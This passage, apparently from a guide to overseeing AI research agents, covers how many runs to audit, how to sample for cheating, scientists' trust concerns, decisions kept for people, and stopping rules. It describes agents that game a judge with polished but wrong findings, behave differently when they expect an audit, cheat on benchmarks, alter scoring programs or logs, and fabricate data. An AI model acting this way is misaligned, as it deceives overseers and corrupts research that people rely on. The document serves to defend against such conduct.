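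In all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This suggests that AI tools could check what is in the paper while an expert looks for what is missing, such as a control experiment or a dataset that the agent dropped. People have not been shown to be better at finding omissions, but they can compare the paper with the original plan.

Kim and colleagues also found that one AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, while another human raised 26%. An AI reviewer can therefore be a useful second reader, but both AI and human reviewers miss many points.

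### How many runs to audit

In the earlier example of drift, the judge rated the careful method, A, successful 60% of the time and the polished method, B, 70% of the time, but A's findings were right 55% of the time and B's only 30%. Auditing some of the runs can remove B's advantage.

Suppose auditors check a random share $q$ of the runs and replace the judge's rating with the truth. The average scores become

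$$\text{A: } 0.60(1-q) + 0.55q, \qquad \text{B: } 0.70(1-q) + 0.30q.$$

B's lead is $0.10(1-q) - 0.25q = 0.10 - 0.35q$, which reaches zero at

$$q = \frac{0.10}{0.35} \approx 29\%.$$

If auditors check 29% of runs, B's share of the trials stays constant. If they check half, its share falls from 50% to 10% in about 16 rounds. Auditing less than 29% still slows B's growth. With 20% of runs audited, B takes about 44 rounds to grow from 10% to half the trials, compared with 14 rounds without audits.

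The audits must be random, and the agents shouldn't be able to tell which runs the auditors will check. Otherwise selection would favour an agent that used one method when it expected an audit and another when it did not.

Real audits also make mistakes. Let $c$ be the chance that an audit passes a right finding minus the chance that it passes a wrong one, so a perfect audit has $c = 1$ and a coin toss has $c = 0$. The designer can also subtract a penalty $P$ from the score of any run that fails its audit. B's advantage then disappears at

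$$q = \frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.25\,c\,(1+P)}.$$

| Audit quality ($c$) | Penalty ($P$) | Share of runs to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 1 | 3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17% |

Using a large penalty for wrong findings instead of audits may save work, but it has drawbacks. Even the careful method is wrong 45% of the time in this example, so the penalty also punishes honest work and could push agents toward safe, trivial questions. It's better to penalise misreporting than being wrong. A penalty also does little if the pipeline copies only its top performer, as Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of laboratories showed.

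The formula also assumes that audits are equally accurate for both methods. Suppose the auditors like polish too, and pass 20% of A's wrong findings but 60% of B's. Even if they check every run, 64% of A's runs pass and 72% of B's do, so more auditing of this kind can't stop the drift. The auditors need to rerun the experiment or use other evidence that polish doesn't affect.

Auditing 29% of runs is expensive. A pipeline with 1,000 runs a week would need about 290 audits, and at four hours each that is full-time work for 29 people. There are a few ways to reduce this:

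- Improve the judge. If B's rating advantage fell from 10 points to 2, accurate audits of about 7% of runs would be enough.
- Audit only the runs that the judge rated as successes, and withdraw the credit if the finding is wrong. If the judge never rejects a right finding, the required share is still 29%, but 29% of a smaller number. In the first round, 61% of runs are rated successes, so the auditors check about 17% of all runs.
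- Use the audits to estimate how good each method is. After 100 accurate audits of each, A would be right in about 55 and B in about 30, a difference of more than three standard errors. The pipeline could then choose between them by these rates and ignore the ratings. This takes 200 audits whether the pipeline does 1,000 runs or 100,000, but agents keep changing their methods, so someone would have to repeat the estimates regularly.

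### Random samples and top results

A random sample can also show how common a problem is, but small samples miss rare problems. A monitor flagged 2.4% of the methods in Anthropic's August 2026 study for cheating. If 2.4% of a pipeline's runs contain cheating and someone reads 50 at random, the chance of missing all of it is

$$(1 - 0.024)^{50} \approx 0.30.$$

If 2.4% of runs involve cheating, a reader needs to check about 125 runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one case, because $0.976^{125} \approx 0.05$. If the reader recognises only half of the cheating, the number doubles to about 250. As a rule of thumb, $n$ clean runs rule out only cheating rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

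Only one flagged method in Anthropic's study reached the top three on its leaderboard, which made it the most important one to catch. A random audit of 125 of the 1,601 methods would have had less than an 8% chance of including it. Reading the top three methods from each of ten searches would take only 30 audits.

Top results need extra checking because people and agents build on them, and because selecting for high scores favors results inflated by errors, such as the rare bug in the earlier example that adds 20 points to a score.

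Auditing only the top results wouldn't be enough. Their error rate is a poor estimate of the rate in the rest of the pipeline, where agents may already be copying a bad practice that hasn't yet produced a top result. A reasonable rule is to audit every result that someone will publish or build on, plus a random sample of everything else, and to keep the figures for the two groups separate.

### What scientists want to verify and keep

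Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, interviewed 17 US scientists about what they would need to trust agents with their own research. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, groups their concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several already checked AI-generated answers against the original publications because they worried about subtle errors and about tools that find only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

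They also wanted to check things that don't appear in the answer, such as which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the method they had asked for, and which files it opened. A pipeline can record all of this automatically. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with AI-generated papers.

The scientists disagreed about which tasks to keep for themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. The right choice can also depend on experience. Automating a familiar procedure saves an expert time, but a trainee may need to do it by hand to learn it. If a field stops training people in its methods, eventually nobody will be able to audit those methods.

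Ai2's interviews show that a correct answer isn't always enough, for example if the agent read confidential data to get it. But Ai2 calls the study exploratory, and 17 people from an existing network can't represent scientists in general. Ai2 also builds scientific tools, and its proposed tests of whether agents follow a field's standards don't exist yet.

Someone also has to answer for the result. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI agent can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. The scientists who use it must therefore oversee it carefully, disclose what it did and answer questions about the research.

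### Decisions to reserve for people

Before the first run, the people in charge should decide which choices the agents may propose but not make. At a minimum, people should decide:

1. What question the pipeline should answer, and what someone will do with the result. This determines how much an undetected error could cost.
2. What the score, the conduct rules and the final test are, and whether to change any of them.
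3. Which data, accounts and outside systems the agents can use, and how long they can run unattended.
4. How much a body of results shows when taken together, including which assumptions the results share.
5. Whether to publish a result, build on it, or train a model on its ratings.
6. When to stop the pipeline, and when to restart it.

A named person should make each decision and have enough time to do it properly. Someone who approves 60 papers in an afternoon is in effect leaving the decisions to the agents.

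People don't need to approve every method or experiment. Approving each one would use up the time they need for the decisions above, and the agents in the weak-to-strong study did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

### Checks before release

The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a Harvard handbook, advises treating the results of fully autonomous research as "leads to verify, not findings to report". To turn a lead into a finding, reviewers can work in this order, starting with the cheapest checks:

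1. Run the automatic checks on the numbers, code and logs, and return the paper to the agent if records are missing.
2. Test the result on data that nobody has used to choose anything.
3. Have an auditing agent, preferably from a different developer, look for errors and point to the evidence for each.
4. Have a person trace the main result back to its runs and decide which of the auditor's warnings are right.
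5. Have an expert compare the paper with the original plan and list what is missing.
6. If the result supports an important decision, list the assumptions it shares with the other evidence, and get at least one result that doesn't depend on them.
7. Have the responsible person sign off on it and disclose what the agents did and what nobody checked.

Most results won't need all seven steps. A faster sorting program may need only the first two, while evidence that a powerful model is safe should go through the whole list.

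If there are more papers than people can check, the pipeline should produce fewer, or it can combine them so there are fewer to review. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new outputs. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, to test how much information it had kept. Nobody has shown yet that this works for safety research.

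### Signs of drift and when to stop

The team should write down its stopping rules before the first run, because it's harder to stop a pipeline whose scores are rising. The limits below are starting points that a team should adjust to its own work:

| Sign to track | How to measure it | When to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise faster than quality | Compare ratings with random audits of the same runs | The gap grows by 10 points and by more than twice its standard error |
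| Gains don't carry over | Compare search scores with held-out scores | Three reported improvements in a row disappear |
| The judge becomes easier to please | Give it copies of recent papers with planted flaws | It accepts flawed papers noticeably more often than at the start |
| Reviewers become less careful | Plant errors in some of the papers they check | They catch less than half of what they caught at the start |
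| Agents settle on a few methods | Count the families of methods in use | No need to pause, but start some agents in other directions |
| Unreviewed work piles up | Estimate the hours needed to review it | The backlog exceeds two weeks of the reviewers' time |

Random audits detect slow drift poorly. In the A and B example, the share of correct findings falls from 52.5% to 43% over 14 rounds. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, auditors would need to check about 430 runs at the start and another 430 in round 14. It takes less work to keep a fixed set of tasks with known answers, hidden from the agents, and have both the current pipeline and an early version attempt them. Comparing their results task by task removes much of the noise.

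When a problem has a background rate, the limit should allow for chance variation. If 2.4% of runs contain minor cheating, a random sample of 125 will include three cases on average. If a team stops the pipeline at eight or more cases, only about 1% of samples will cause a false alarm. If the rate tripled, the rule would have about a two-thirds chance of stopping the pipeline on the first sample and would probably stop it by the second.

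The team should stop the pipeline the first time an agent reads the final test data, changes the scoring program or the logs, or invents data for a result that other agents have used. It should also do so if it can no longer reconstruct how the pipeline produced its main results.

Before restarting, the team needs to find the first run the problem affected, remove everything built on it, fix the cause, and confirm the fix on new data. This requires good records, like DiscoveryAgent's. If the developer has also trained the model on ratings from the affected runs, the team has to go back to a version from before that training.
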